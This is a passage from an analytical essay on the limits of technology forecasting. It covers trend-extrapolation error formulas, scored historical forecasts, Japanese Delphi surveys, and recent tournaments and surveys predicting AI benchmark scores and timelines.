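| 600 | 179,700 | 35.8 million | 5.3 billion |

Doubling the number of technologies multiplies the number of possible pairs by about 4, groups of three by about 8 and groups of four by about 16. If useful combinations themselves become technologies, the number of technologies grows further. A forecaster who could examine a million combinations would cover nearly a quarter of the groups of three in the first row, but less than 3 percent of those in the second.

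Most combinations are useless, though, and people will try only a tiny fraction of them. In a 1998 theory of growth based on combining ideas, the economist Martin Weitzman argued that people's ability to develop promising ideas, not the supply of ideas, would eventually limit growth. If inventors have the time and money to try 1,000 combinations a year, they will try 1,000 whether there are a million or a billion to choose from. Having more possible combinations makes it harder to guess which inventions will appear, but doesn't necessarily lead to more inventions.

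A forecaster does not always need to know which discoveries will be made. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) forecasts solar module prices by treating each technology's improvement as a trend with random variation. The forecast gives a range of likely prices without identifying the discoveries that will lower them. MacIntyre accepted that people can often predict totals and averages when they cannot predict individual events. According to *After Virtue, 3rd edition*, a university outline of his book, he counted statistical regularities and the things people do on a schedule among the predictable parts of human life.

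Such a trend may stop or reverse when the circumstances that produced it change, which is why Popper distinguished trends from scientific laws. Even a smooth total can mislead forecasters. In 2005 the physicist Theodore Modis fitted an S-shaped curve, which rises quickly and then levels off, to the spread of the internet. It implied that use would settle at around 72 percent of the population. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, report that use in the United States has reached about 92 percent and is still rising, though they add that Modis offered his figure as notional and not as strict science.

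A correct forecast of a total may also leave out what someone needs to know. A person choosing a career in solar power wants to know which country will make the modules and which skills the factories will need, but a good price forecast includes neither. Combination could therefore plausibly make particular products, companies and jobs harder to foresee, even in a field whose overall progress stays steady.

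### Plans and laws that take too long

A plan can fail because the world changes before anyone finishes carrying it out. The Independent's columnist gave the example of computer companies in the 1990s, which took about 18 months to design and market a new machine and found it too hard to foresee the market that far ahead. They turned to just-in-time manufacturing, in which a factory makes goods as orders arrive instead of stocking up based on a forecast.

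Lawmakers have to look further ahead. If a law takes three years to write and pass, and should then work for ten, they need some idea of the world thirteen years after they begin. In 1986 the US Congress let investigators obtain emails without a search warrant if the emails had been on a provider's server for more than 180 days. Storage was scarce then, and few people left messages on a server that long. The rule was still in force when free webmail made it normal to keep years of private messages online.

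Waiting for more information has risks too. The British scholar David Collingridge described the dilemma in 1980. Governments can change a technology most easily while it is new, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, people and businesses may depend on it. If a technology spreads faster, governments have less time to act after its effects become visible and before they become hard to reverse.

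The German philosopher Hermann Lübbe gave this experience a more general name, the "contraction of the present". By "the present" he meant the period over which past experience is still a reliable guide to the future. If a method learned at 20 still works at 60, the present in that respect lasts at least 40 years, but if the method is obsolete by 30, the present has shrunk to at most ten. Lübbe thought faster social and cultural innovation was causing this contraction.

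The sociologist Hartmut Rosa made the idea part of a theory of modern life in *Social Acceleration* (2005). He distinguished faster technology from faster social change, which he defined as an increase in the rate at which experience and expectations become unreliable. In one of his examples, occupations in early modern Europe often passed from one generation to the next. Later, people more often chose an occupation and kept it for life, and now they may change occupation several times. A parent's experience, and eventually a person's own earlier experience, therefore becomes a less reliable guide.

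*Un avenir commun au sein de la société numérique* ("A common future in digital society", 2025) contains a recent version of the idea. It connects ecological upheaval and a technological singularity, two expectations that seem to be opposites but both lead to futures people cannot picture. Combined with a fading belief in progress, they confine people to the present, a condition the work calls "algorithmic presentism". But this concerns what people can imagine, and people who have lost a shared story about the future may still forecast energy prices as well as before.

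Life has also become more predictable in some ways. In 1800, about four in ten of the world's children died before the age of five, so parents could not count on any particular child growing up. Now about 96 percent survive to that age. A farmer with a modern weather forecast and crop insurance can plan with more confidence than one without them. Lübbe's idea fits occupations and products better than it fits survival.

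It is also unclear whether important new technology is arriving faster. Fisher and Severini cite research suggesting that the productivity of research halves about every 13 years, and point out that productivity growth has slowed in most industrialised countries over recent decades. These measures could miss technologies that change how people live without raising output much. Still, if technology overall isn't arriving faster, laws may come late more because legislatures are slow than because the future has become harder to predict.

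Institutions can also adapt to need less foresight. Computer companies did this when they stopped building machines for a market 18 months away. Popper similarly recommended that governments tackle one specific problem at a time, watch for unintended effects and correct them. This works less well when a decision is hard to reverse, such as where to build a power station, or when harm takes years to appear.

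### Forecasts that change what people do

A forecast of human behaviour, unlike a forecast of an eclipse, can change what it predicts, because the people involved may read it. Popper gave the example of a prediction that share prices will rise for three days and then fall. If investors believe the prediction, they will sell on the third day, and prices will fall a day early.

A forecast can also help bring about what it describes. Fisher and Severini argue that the belief that AGI is inevitable does this, because governments and companies that expect someone to build it have a strong reason to try to be first. If AGI becomes inevitable, they write, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed it was. A forecaster would then have to predict both how hard the technical problems are and how many people will believe the forecast.

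Prediction gets harder when people are trying to predict one another. MacIntyre described two rivals who each try to guess the other's next move. To do so, each must guess what the other expects, and then what the other expects them to expect. Each also tries to be hard to predict. An AI company deciding when to release a model may be in this position if its choice depends on when it thinks a competitor will release one.

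But reactions do not always ruin a forecast. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that a correct public forecast can exist even when people respond to it, as long as their response changes smoothly and the forecaster understands it. Suppose 1,200 drivers would use a road if they heard no forecast, and every 2 cars in the forecast persuade 1 driver to stay away. If the forecaster announces 1,200 cars, only 600 will come, but if the forecaster announces 800, 400 drivers will stay away and the other 800 will come, as forecast.

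Reactions to a forecast can also make the future easier to predict. Chip companies long used Moore's law as a target, and the industry published roadmaps so that suppliers knew what equipment chipmakers would need and when. Because everyone planned for the same pace, each company could rely more on the others to keep it. Only some reactions reduce how far ahead people can predict, chiefly those that are hard to anticipate or that give people a reason to act against the forecast. For the problem to get worse, forecasts would have to reach more people who respond in these ways, or people would have to respond faster. Both seem plausible for AI, where a forecast can influence investors and governments within days, but neither is an established trend.

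### Results that developers keep to themselves

Forecasters need to know the current state of technology before they can predict its future. MacIntyre noted that competitors have an interest in keeping one another badly informed, and that those who deceive their rivals usually mislead outside observers too. He concluded, oddly, that people about to lose are easier to predict than people about to win. In AI, outsiders may therefore know least about the company doing the most important work, as when Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence.

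In the simple case from the first section, an observer with a starting error of 1 percent could predict four years ahead. If secrecy raises that error to 4 percent, the observer can predict only two years ahead, even though the technology is just as regular as before.

Secrecy is not new, since governments hid whole weapons programmes in the twentieth century. It also does not reduce how far ahead insiders can predict. If companies always reveal their results six months late, outsiders remain six months behind, and their disadvantage does not grow.

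That last objection holds only while progress keeps the same pace. A fixed delay matters more when progress is faster, as it does for a rival company a few months behind the leader. A six-month delay hides growth by a factor of about 1.8 if the ability of AI models doubles every seven months, and about 3.2 if it doubles every 3.6 months. Outsiders would therefore know less and less about the current technology as progress sped up, even if companies became no more secretive. A company could largely reverse this loss by publishing what it already knows, though it could not publish knowledge that does not yet exist.

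### Telling a real loss from a feeling

People have often felt that the world was changing faster than they could follow. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams used the growth of coal extraction to argue for a general law of acceleration. He later extended it to human thought and expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Veitas and Weinbaum accept that people during the Scientific Revolution, or at the library of Alexandria, may have had a similar sense of living on the brink.

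Examples chosen from memory are not much better as evidence. The Independent's columnist had just travelled from San Francisco to Atlanta by car, jet and train. He argued that forecasters in 1700 and 1800 could each have predicted how people would make that journey a century later, because people would still be using horses, and that only a forecaster in 1900 would have failed. But a railway reached California in 1869, so the forecast from 1800 would have been wrong too. Travel also became easier to forecast once jets had matured, even as computers and telephones became harder to forecast. Someone in 1975 who predicted that people would cross the United States by jet 50 years later would have been right.

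A fair test of whether foresight is eroding would compare forecasts made equally far ahead in different periods, judged by the same standard. If it is eroding, ten-year forecasts made in the 2010s should have done worse than ten-year forecasts made in the 1980s. The failure of long forecasts does not by itself show erosion, because Hanson's fog of possibilities thickens with distance at any date. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) offers evidence that distance makes forecasting harder, citing an earlier finding that 38 percent of technology forecasts for less than ten years ahead were accurate, but only 14 percent of those for more than 11 years.

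A change in the mix of questions can also lower forecasters' overall score. Suppose they are right 60 percent of the time about established technologies and 20 percent of the time about new ones. If new technologies make up a quarter of the questions, the overall score is 50 percent. If they make up three-quarters, it is 30 percent, even though forecasters are as good as before at each kind. This fall would be a loss of foresight for society if new technologies had become a larger share of what people depend on, but not if researchers had only become more interested in them. A good study would report both the overall score and the score for each kind.

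The forecasters should also be equally well informed and make a similar effort. *Technological Excellence Requires Human and Social Context* (2026) criticises foresight in research policy for often being narrow and short-term, and for sometimes being an extra section that applicants add to a grant proposal. If institutions stop trying to look 20 years ahead, their published forecasts will cover shorter periods even if the future has not become harder to predict. Forecasters may also choose a shorter period out of caution. The economist Daron Acemoglu deliberately looked no more than ten years ahead when he estimated AI's economic effects, so his limit does not show how far ahead anyone could forecast.

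A simple mechanical forecast, such as that each trend will continue, would help to separate these causes. It requires no effort or talent, and researchers can apply it in the same way to data from any decade. If its errors grow over the decades for forecasts made equally far ahead, the world has probably become harder to predict by that method. If only the experts' errors grow, the experts or their information may be at fault.

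Each mechanism would also affect forecasts differently. If secrecy is shortening horizons, forecasts made inside AI companies should stay accurate while outsiders' forecasts get worse. If unforeseeable discoveries are responsible, both should get worse. If combination is the main cause, forecasts of prices and totals should stay accurate for longer than forecasts of particular products. To find out how much people's reactions matter, researchers could ask forecasters to predict many similar events, publish a random half of the forecasts, and seal the rest until the events are over. If reactions are making the future harder to predict, the sealed forecasts should be more accurate, and their advantage should grow over the years.

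## How far ahead technology can be forecast

The simplest mechanical way to forecast technology is to extend a trend. Under Moore's law, for example, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Researchers later found that the costs of many other products also fall by a roughly constant percentage each year, though usually a much smaller one. The term "Moore's law" is also used more broadly for any steady exponential improvement.

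Wright's law links cost to experience instead of time. The engineer Theodore Wright proposed it in 1936 after studying the cost of building aircraft. Each time the total number of units ever made doubles, the cost of a unit falls by the same percentage. If that percentage is 20 and the 1,000th unit costs $100, the 2,000th will cost $80 and the 4,000th $64.

The two laws give the same forecast while production grows steadily. If total production doubles every three years, Wright's law implies that costs fall 20 percent every three years, which is a constant percentage per year, as Moore's law also predicts. Suppose instead that the factory stops expanding once it has made 1,000 units, then makes 1,000 a year. The next doubling takes one year, and the two after that take two and four years. Under Wright's law the cost now falls more and more slowly, while under Moore's law it keeps falling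 by the same percentage each year. Anyone using Wright's law therefore has to forecast production too. *How predictable is technological progress?* cites an earlier comparison across many technologies that found the two laws about equally accurate.

### Testing trends on past prices

The economists Doyne Farmer and François Lafond wrote that paper to find out how far people can trust such trends. They gathered yearly costs or prices for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar modules, industrial chemicals, beer and DNA sequencing, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen.

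Their method takes the latest cost and assumes it will keep changing at its recent average rate. They worked with logarithms, so a halving counts as the same change at any price. They also assumed that surprises last. If solar modules cost 20 percent more than expected this year, the forecast for every later year rises by 20 percent, because the method does not assume a return to the old trend.

This makes it possible to calculate how large the errors should be. Let σ be the volatility, meaning the typical size of a year's surprise, and m the number of years of data. In the simplest version, the variance of the error τ years ahead is

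σ²(τ + τ²/m)

On a log scale, the error of a forecast τ years ahead has variance σ²(τ + τ²/m), where σ is the yearly volatility and m is the number of years of past data. The first term comes from future surprises, since each year adds one with variance σ². The second comes from error in the estimated trend. An average over m years has variance σ²/m, and the same error repeats in each of the τ years ahead, which multiplies its variance by τ². With 20 years of data and a volatility of 0.15, the typical error ten years ahead is a factor of about 1.8.

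Farmer and Lafond tested this by hindcasting, which means forecasting from a past date without using later data. For each possible starting year, they estimated the trend from the five latest yearly changes and forecast up to 20 years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with what happened.

The forecast errors grew with the number of years ahead much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. The likely reason is that surprises tend to come in runs, so a year of unusually fast progress is often followed by another. Adding one number to represent this tendency, the same for every technology, made the predicted errors match the real ones well over nearly the whole 20 years. That number was chosen to fit the errors, so the match in their overall size is not independent evidence. The match in how the errors grow is stronger evidence, because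 the same number had to work for forecasts from 1 to 20 years ahead.

Some trends in the data changed abruptly, but not often or drastically enough to make the forecasts useless. Over the longest forecast periods, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted, though few technologies had enough data to show this.

The result applies to technologies that kept improving, and a forecaster can't be sure in advance which those will be. Farmer and Lafond left out crude oil, whose price showed no clear trend, and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. *Don't Feel Bad If You Can't Predict the Future*, in Communications of the ACM, points out that most trends eventually reach a limit, and gives the example of transistors shrinking towards the size of a few atoms.

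Farmer and Lafond forecast that the price of solar modules, which was $0.82 per watt in 2013, would keep falling by about 10 percent a year. They estimated about a 5 percent chance that modules would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013. They also showed how to forecast whether one technology will become cheaper than another by a given date. If a rival cost a third as much as solar in 2013 and stayed at that price on average, solar would have an even chance of being cheaper by about 2024.

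Their rougher extrapolation of solar power use was less successful. It suggested that solar could supply 20 percent of the world's energy by 2027. In 2024 solar supplied only about 7 percent of the world's electricity, and electricity is only part of energy use. They had offered the figure without good error estimates and had warned that production strays from exponential growth more than cost does. The prediction horizon can therefore be much longer for a technology's price than for its use.

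### From errors to a prediction horizon

Farmer and Lafond did not calculate prediction horizons, but their formula gives one as soon as a forecaster decides how much error to tolerate. As an illustration, suppose the forecaster accepts a standard deviation of a factor of two, so that the real cost falls between half and double the forecast about two-thirds of the time. The logarithm of 2 is 0.693, so the horizon T is the solution of

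σ²(T + T²/m) = 0.693²

The table shows how far ahead technology can be forecast for two levels of volatility and two lengths of record. The last column uses doubled squared errors, as the hindcasts suggest.

| Volatility σ | Years of data m | Horizon in years | Horizon with squared errors doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 20 | 13.0 | 7.7 |
| 0.15 | 5 | 8.1 | 5.2 |
| 0.30 | 20 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| 0.30 | 5 | 3.2 | 1.9 |

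In the equation, the forecast horizon gets shorter when progress is more erratic or when there are fewer years of useful data, but it does not depend on the speed of progress. A forecaster can see as far ahead when costs fall 40 percent a year as when they fall 4 percent, if the variation is the same. Many measures of AI ability go back only a few years, which is a reason to expect short horizons for them even if the trends look smooth.

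The same calculation for five of the technologies in the data, assuming 20 years of records for each, gives very different horizons.

| Technology | Average yearly fall in cost | Volatility σ | Horizon by the simple formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-and-white televisions | 7% | 0.08 | 30 years |
| Solar modules | 10% | 0.15 | 13 years |
| Transistors | 39% | 0.24 | 6.3 years |
| Computer memory (DRAM) | 36% | 0.38 | 2.9 years |
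| DNA sequencing | 57% | 0.83 | 8 months |

Transistors got cheaper slightly faster than computer memory did, but their forecast horizon is more than twice as long because their progress was steadier. Across all 53 technologies, however, those that improved faster usually did so less steadily. Farmer and Lafond found that volatility was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement, both measured in logarithms. They knew of no reason to expect this relationship, but suggested that faster improvement might amplify fluctuations, or that investors might face a trade-off between risk and return.

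This relationship could connect the two views. By that rule, a technology that improves at a rate of 0.1 a year has a horizon of about 24 years, and one that improves at 0.2 a year has a horizon of about 11. If the rule also holds when a single technology speeds up, then faster progress would shorten the forecast horizon even without a superhuman mind. Costs fall about 11-fold within the longer horizon and 8-fold within the shorter one, so a forecaster could still foresee most of the same progress, but people would have about half as many years to prepare for it. Applying the rule to a single technology is a guess, because the data come from different technologies and not from the same technology at different speeds.

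If the world changes so much that old data mislead, a forecaster should discard them, which makes m smaller. A shrinking m would be a numerical version of Lübbe's contraction of the present. Farmer and Lafond tested forecasts based on 4 to 16 years of data and found that longer records reduced errors about as much as they should if the trends were stable. For the costs of these technologies, data from 16 years earlier still improved the forecasts.

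### Forecasts of inventions

People often want forecasts about technologies that nobody has built yet, which have no trend to extrapolate. Forecasters rely on judgment for these, and researchers can score their forecasts only by waiting to see whether the inventions arrive.

In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright asked eight experts to rate each one on a five-point scale and published the results in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). About 45 percent of the forecasts had come true. The best included cheap worldwide communication, widespread use of computers in business, and satellite broadcasts to homes. The worst included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

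Muehlhauser (2016) argues in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* that Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates. He takes this to mean that they expected that share of the innovations to happen, though he admits that the wording is ambiguous. The Brier score, a common way to score such forecasts, is the average squared gap between forecast probabilities and outcomes, so lower is better. If they had given each innovation a probability of 92.5 percent, their Brier score would have been about 0.47. Someone who knew nothing and gave each innovation a probability of 50 percent would have scored 0.25.

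Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti of the US Army Research Laboratory found that forecasts of military technology were much more accurate in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon*. They took 81 predictions about the year 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, including an adventure novel. Ten senior army scientists judged whether each technology existed anywhere in the world, giving partial credit for partial success. The average score was 0.76.

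In both studies, forecasters did best on information technology. Albright's experts approved about 80 percent of the forecasts on computers and communication, but fewer than half of those in other fields. In the military study, predictions averaged 0.87 for sensing, communication and cyber warfare, and 0.65 for weapons, armour and vehicles. Albright attributes the difference to the steady trends computing already had in 1967, which let forecasters work out what cheaper and faster machines would make possible. A fast-moving field can therefore be easier to forecast than a slow one, which agrees with the horizon calculation.

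### What counts as a hit

The military result is hard to reconcile with the previous section's 14 percent success rate for forecasts of more than ten years, but much of the gap may come from the scoring. Fye, Mullins and colleagues, whose work produced the 14 percent figure, allowed an error of up to 30 percent of the time between the forecast and the predicted year. For a 1990 forecast of an invention in 2010, the invention had to arrive between 2004 and 2016. Kott and Perconti asked only whether the technology existed by the deadline, so an arrival in 1995 would also have counted.

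Forecasters are often right about what will come and wrong about when. In the 1960s, researchers at MIT predicted that people would commonly buy computing as a utility by the 1980s. Cloud computing is similar to what they predicted, but it arrived about 30 years late, according to the Communications of the ACM article. An investor would have lost money on that forecast, but it might have been useful to a government considering whether to eventually regulate such a service.

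Luke Muehlhauser looked for long-range forecasting records that would help a charitable foundation decide how much to rely on such forecasts, and he commissioned Mullins to produce a new study of them. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser 2019) reports that he learned little from any of these records, partly because so many of the forecasts were vague. In 1964, for example, someone predicted that automation would have advanced by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". It is unclear whether a machine that does well on intelligence tests and nothing else would count.

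Even precise forecasts need a stated tolerance. A 1972 forecast put atmospheric carbon dioxide at 380 parts per million by 2000, but the actual level that year was about 370. The forecast counts as correct if the allowed error is 5 percent, but not if it is 1 percent.

Muehlhauser also found that forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and that researchers seldom had a simple alternative to compare the forecasts with. Without one, a high score may only mean that the questions were easy. A small study that Kott and Perconti describe allows a rough comparison with chance. In 1981, researchers wrote 18 scenarios for mental health care and predicted that nine would happen by 2011 and nine would not. They were right about 13, or 72 percent. Tossing a coin for each scenario would get at least 13 right about one time in 20, so the result is probably not luck, but it doesn't prove great foresight.

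The scorers' choices can also shift the results. Kott and Perconti left out predictions that were too vague to judge and removed the caveats from the rest, so that "X may be available if research goes well" became "X will be available". Removing the caveats could make the forecasters look worse than they were. Mixing sources could have the same effect, since one predicted electromagnetic guns on aircraft by 2020 and another predicted that there would be none.

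| Forecasts | Number scored | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener, 1967 | 100 | Experts rated the forecast good and fulfilled | About 45% |
| Mental health care, 1981 | 18 | The scenario happened, or failed to happen, as predicted | 72% |
| Military technology, 1990s | 81 | The technology existed, with partial credit | 76% |
| Technology more than ten years ahead, various dates | not given | It arrived near the predicted year | 14% |

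None of these percentages accounts for inventions that nobody predicted. In 1892, the American Press Association asked 74 prominent people to describe the world of the 1990s. They expected railways and pneumatic tubes to be the main forms of transport, and none of them foresaw broadcasting, genetic engineering or the computer. A forecaster in 1892 could have made 100 correct predictions without mentioning any of these three. Kott and Perconti acknowledge that this seriously limits their study. It is an even more serious problem for testing whether foresight is eroding, because people who feel they can no longer see ahead are often thinking of inventions they never expected.

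### Whether accuracy has fallen

Published success rates are very weak evidence that forecasting has improved, because the studies behind them cover different subjects and define success differently. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found that less than half of American predictions from those years had come true or were in the process of doing so. Kahn and Wiener's rate was similar, and the military forecasters of the 1990s did much better. Wise's findings about the forecasters themselves are more useful. Specialists were no better than other people at predicting developments in their own fields, and everyone was worse at predicting the effects of technology than the technology itself.

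Japan has the closest thing to a fair comparison between generations. Since 1971, its government has surveyed experts roughly every five years about technologies that might arrive in the next 30 years. The surveys use the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire, see a summary of everyone's answers and answer again. The first survey covered 644 topics and the fifth, in 1992, covered 1,149. Panels of experts later classed each topic as fully, partly or not realised (Yokoo, 2011, *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*).

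The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) compares the first five surveys about 20 years after each took place.

| Survey | Topics fully realised | Topics at least partly realised | Topics that experts had expected soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 28% | 64% | 24% |
| 1977 | 21% | 84% | 32% |
| 1982 | 20% | 71% | 27% |
| 1987 | 16% | 71% | 13% |
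| 1992 | 10% | 68% | 2% |

The share of fully realised topics fell with every survey, from 28 to 10 percent, but this is weaker evidence of eroding foresight than it appears. The share that were at least partly realised was slightly higher for 1992 than for 1971, and the kinds of topics had changed. Experts expected about a quarter of the topics in the 1971 survey to arrive soon, but almost none of those in the 1992 survey, and topics with distant dates are less likely to be fully realised within 20 years.

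A rough calculation suggests that this change in expected dates could explain the overall fall between 1971 and 1992, but it cannot by itself account for the early part. If 89 percent of the topics expected soon and 9 percent of the others came fully true in every survey, the total would be 28 percent for 1971 and 10 percent for 1992, matching the observed figures even with no decline in foresight. However, the same rates would give 34 percent for 1977 and 30 percent for 1982, whereas the actual figures were 21 and 20 percent.

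Another possible explanation is that the mix of topics changed. Between 1971 and 1982, the share of topics about widespread use of a technology, rather than its invention or first practical use, rose from 19 to 31 percent. The Institute for Future Engineering notes that assessors find it hard to say when use has become widespread, and often class such topics as partly realised. That would lower the first column and raise the second, as happened between those two surveys. The panels of assessors also changed over the years, and some may have been stricter than others.

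The figures for partial realisation are steadier, but the standard for it is very loose. In 1992, experts expected AI that imitates human thought processes by 2017 and tourist flights around the Earth by 2016, and assessors classed both as partly realised at the end of 2009. With a standard this loose, the figure could stay near 70 percent even if forecasts were getting noticeably worse.

A low rate of realisation doesn't necessarily mean the forecasts were bad. If experts in 1992 expected something in 2018, its absence in 2009 was not an error. The assessors did not compare the predicted years with the actual ones because it was often too hard to say when a technology had arrived. Some topics also failed because something better replaced them. Experts in 1992 predicted a worldwide telephone-based data network called ISDN by 2004, but the internet replaced it. They were wrong about the technology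 but right that people nearly everywhere would be able to exchange data.

Experts have expected some advances too early and others too late. In 1977, they expected a practical way to stop cancer from spreading by 1993. Later surveys moved the date to 1999 or later, then 2002 or later, then 2007 or later, so it stayed about 15 years away. By contrast, shortly before scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in February 1997, experts answering the sixth survey expected livestock to be cloned from body cells in 2015. Yokoo sees this as a weakness of the Delphi method, which reports the middle of expert opinion and can hide the views of the few people who expect a breakthrough.

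The life sciences had many such early arrivals. In the 1992 survey, experts expected 46 topics in that field to be realised after 2010, but assessors found that 29 of them had been at least partly realised by the end of 2009. In energy and in space, only one or two topics arrived early. If technology is becoming harder to forecast, that may be true only in some fields.

*Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (Institute for Future Engineering, 2023) suggests that the broad success rate has not fallen since. It assessed 1,596 topics, mostly from the surveys of 1997 and 2001, and found about 70 percent at least partly realised, almost the same as for the surveys of the 1980s. The topics include 147 from 1992 that an earlier assessment had already classed as unrealised, which if anything should have lowered the rate. But the assessment uses the same lenient measure,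 counting partly realised topics as successes, and gives no separate figures for each survey.

The Japanese record therefore does not show whether foresight has eroded. A researcher could run the mechanical test described in the previous section on Farmer and Lafond's price data by sorting the forecast errors by decade instead of combining them. The comparison would have to use similar technologies in every decade, because many of the chemical price series end by 1972 and later decades contain a larger share of computer hardware and other volatile technologies.

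## How forecasts of AI progress have fared

People have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of the 95 put it 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The predictions contradicted one another, and the newer ones looked much like older ones that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' dates were no different from other people's, but Katja Grace of AI Impacts later traced that finding to a spreadsheet error, which they acknowledged.

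Forecasters kept predicting that AI was about 20 years away, which suggests that they were picking a comfortably distant date rather than estimating when AI would arrive. In more recent studies, forecasters predict test scores, revenue and other things that researchers can check within a few years.

### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, 169 people took part in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change or nuclear weapons, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts.

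Both groups had expected much less progress in AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
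| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If the four outcomes were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' estimates and about 1 in 500 by the specialists'. But all four depended on how quickly language models improved. A forecaster who misjudged that would get all of them wrong, so the results are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones.

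The same forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from specialists. Machines removed about 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the two groups had forecast 32 and 60 times as much. General pessimism about technology therefore doesn't explain their low forecasts for AI. To correct the forecasts, someone would have had to know in 2022 to raise the ones for AI and lower the ones for climate technology.

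Across all questions, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two mechanical rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but still no more accurate than extending the trend.

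Accuracy on these questions also did not show whose long-term views to trust. The institute found almost no correlation between how accurately people had forecast events up to 2025 and how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100.

### Forecasts for 2025

The website AI Digest ran a survey around the end of 2024 in which 421 people forecast AI progress over the following year. Epoch AI describes them as mostly junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress. Half of them thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They predicted AI test scores much more accurately than the tournament's forecasters had, although they were forecasting only one year ahead.

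| Test | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Actual score | Actual gain as share of predicted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 78% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
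| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 102% |

While the survey was open, OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score on SWE-bench Verified to 71.7 percent. Measured from that level, the actual gain was only 56 percent of the predicted gain.

Respondents were less accurate about AI's effects in the world. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6 percent did.

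About half of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure. The survey gave respondents a figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December the true figure was about $6.4 billion, or 1.36 times as much. Respondents forecast 3.4-fold growth from the figure they saw, but actual growth from December was about 4.8-fold, or 1.4 times as much. The two errors were similar in size, and multiplied together they give the roughly twofold shortfall. Better reporting by the companies would have removed only the error in the starting figure.

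People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the test scores about as well as people who expected them later, so the scores don't show which date is right. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* remarks, though, that the first group's accuracy would naively suggest AI is on track for 2030. The two groups may disagree mainly about how well a high test score predicts the ability to do a job.

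The AI Futures Project's own scenario, *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes a takeoff in which AI takes over coding and then improves itself to superintelligence during 2027. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concludes that measurable progress ran at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. At that pace, the 21 months from publication to the start of 2027 would become about 32, and the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in compute and staff, the project moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

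The 65 percent figure is an average by category, which the project preferred because seven of the 15 predictions were about compute. The average across all 15 predictions is 75 percent, and the median is 84 percent. The score for METR's task time horizon depends on which forecast is used. Progress was slightly ahead of a central path from the project's model, but ran at 66 percent of the pace on the chart the project originally published, which contained an error. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion.

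The project graded its own work, which is a reason for caution, but its scenario was specific enough to be proved wrong. Few people who expect an intelligence explosion make forecasts this specific. So far, only the predictions about the lead-up have been tested, because the scenario put the explosion itself in 2027.

### The expert panel

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying a standing panel every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its 339 experts, who include highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. For many quantities, each person gives a low, a middle and a high estimate, chosen so that the true value should fall between the low and high estimates half the time. Researchers can later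 check whether the middle estimates were too low on average and, separately, whether the ranges were too narrow.

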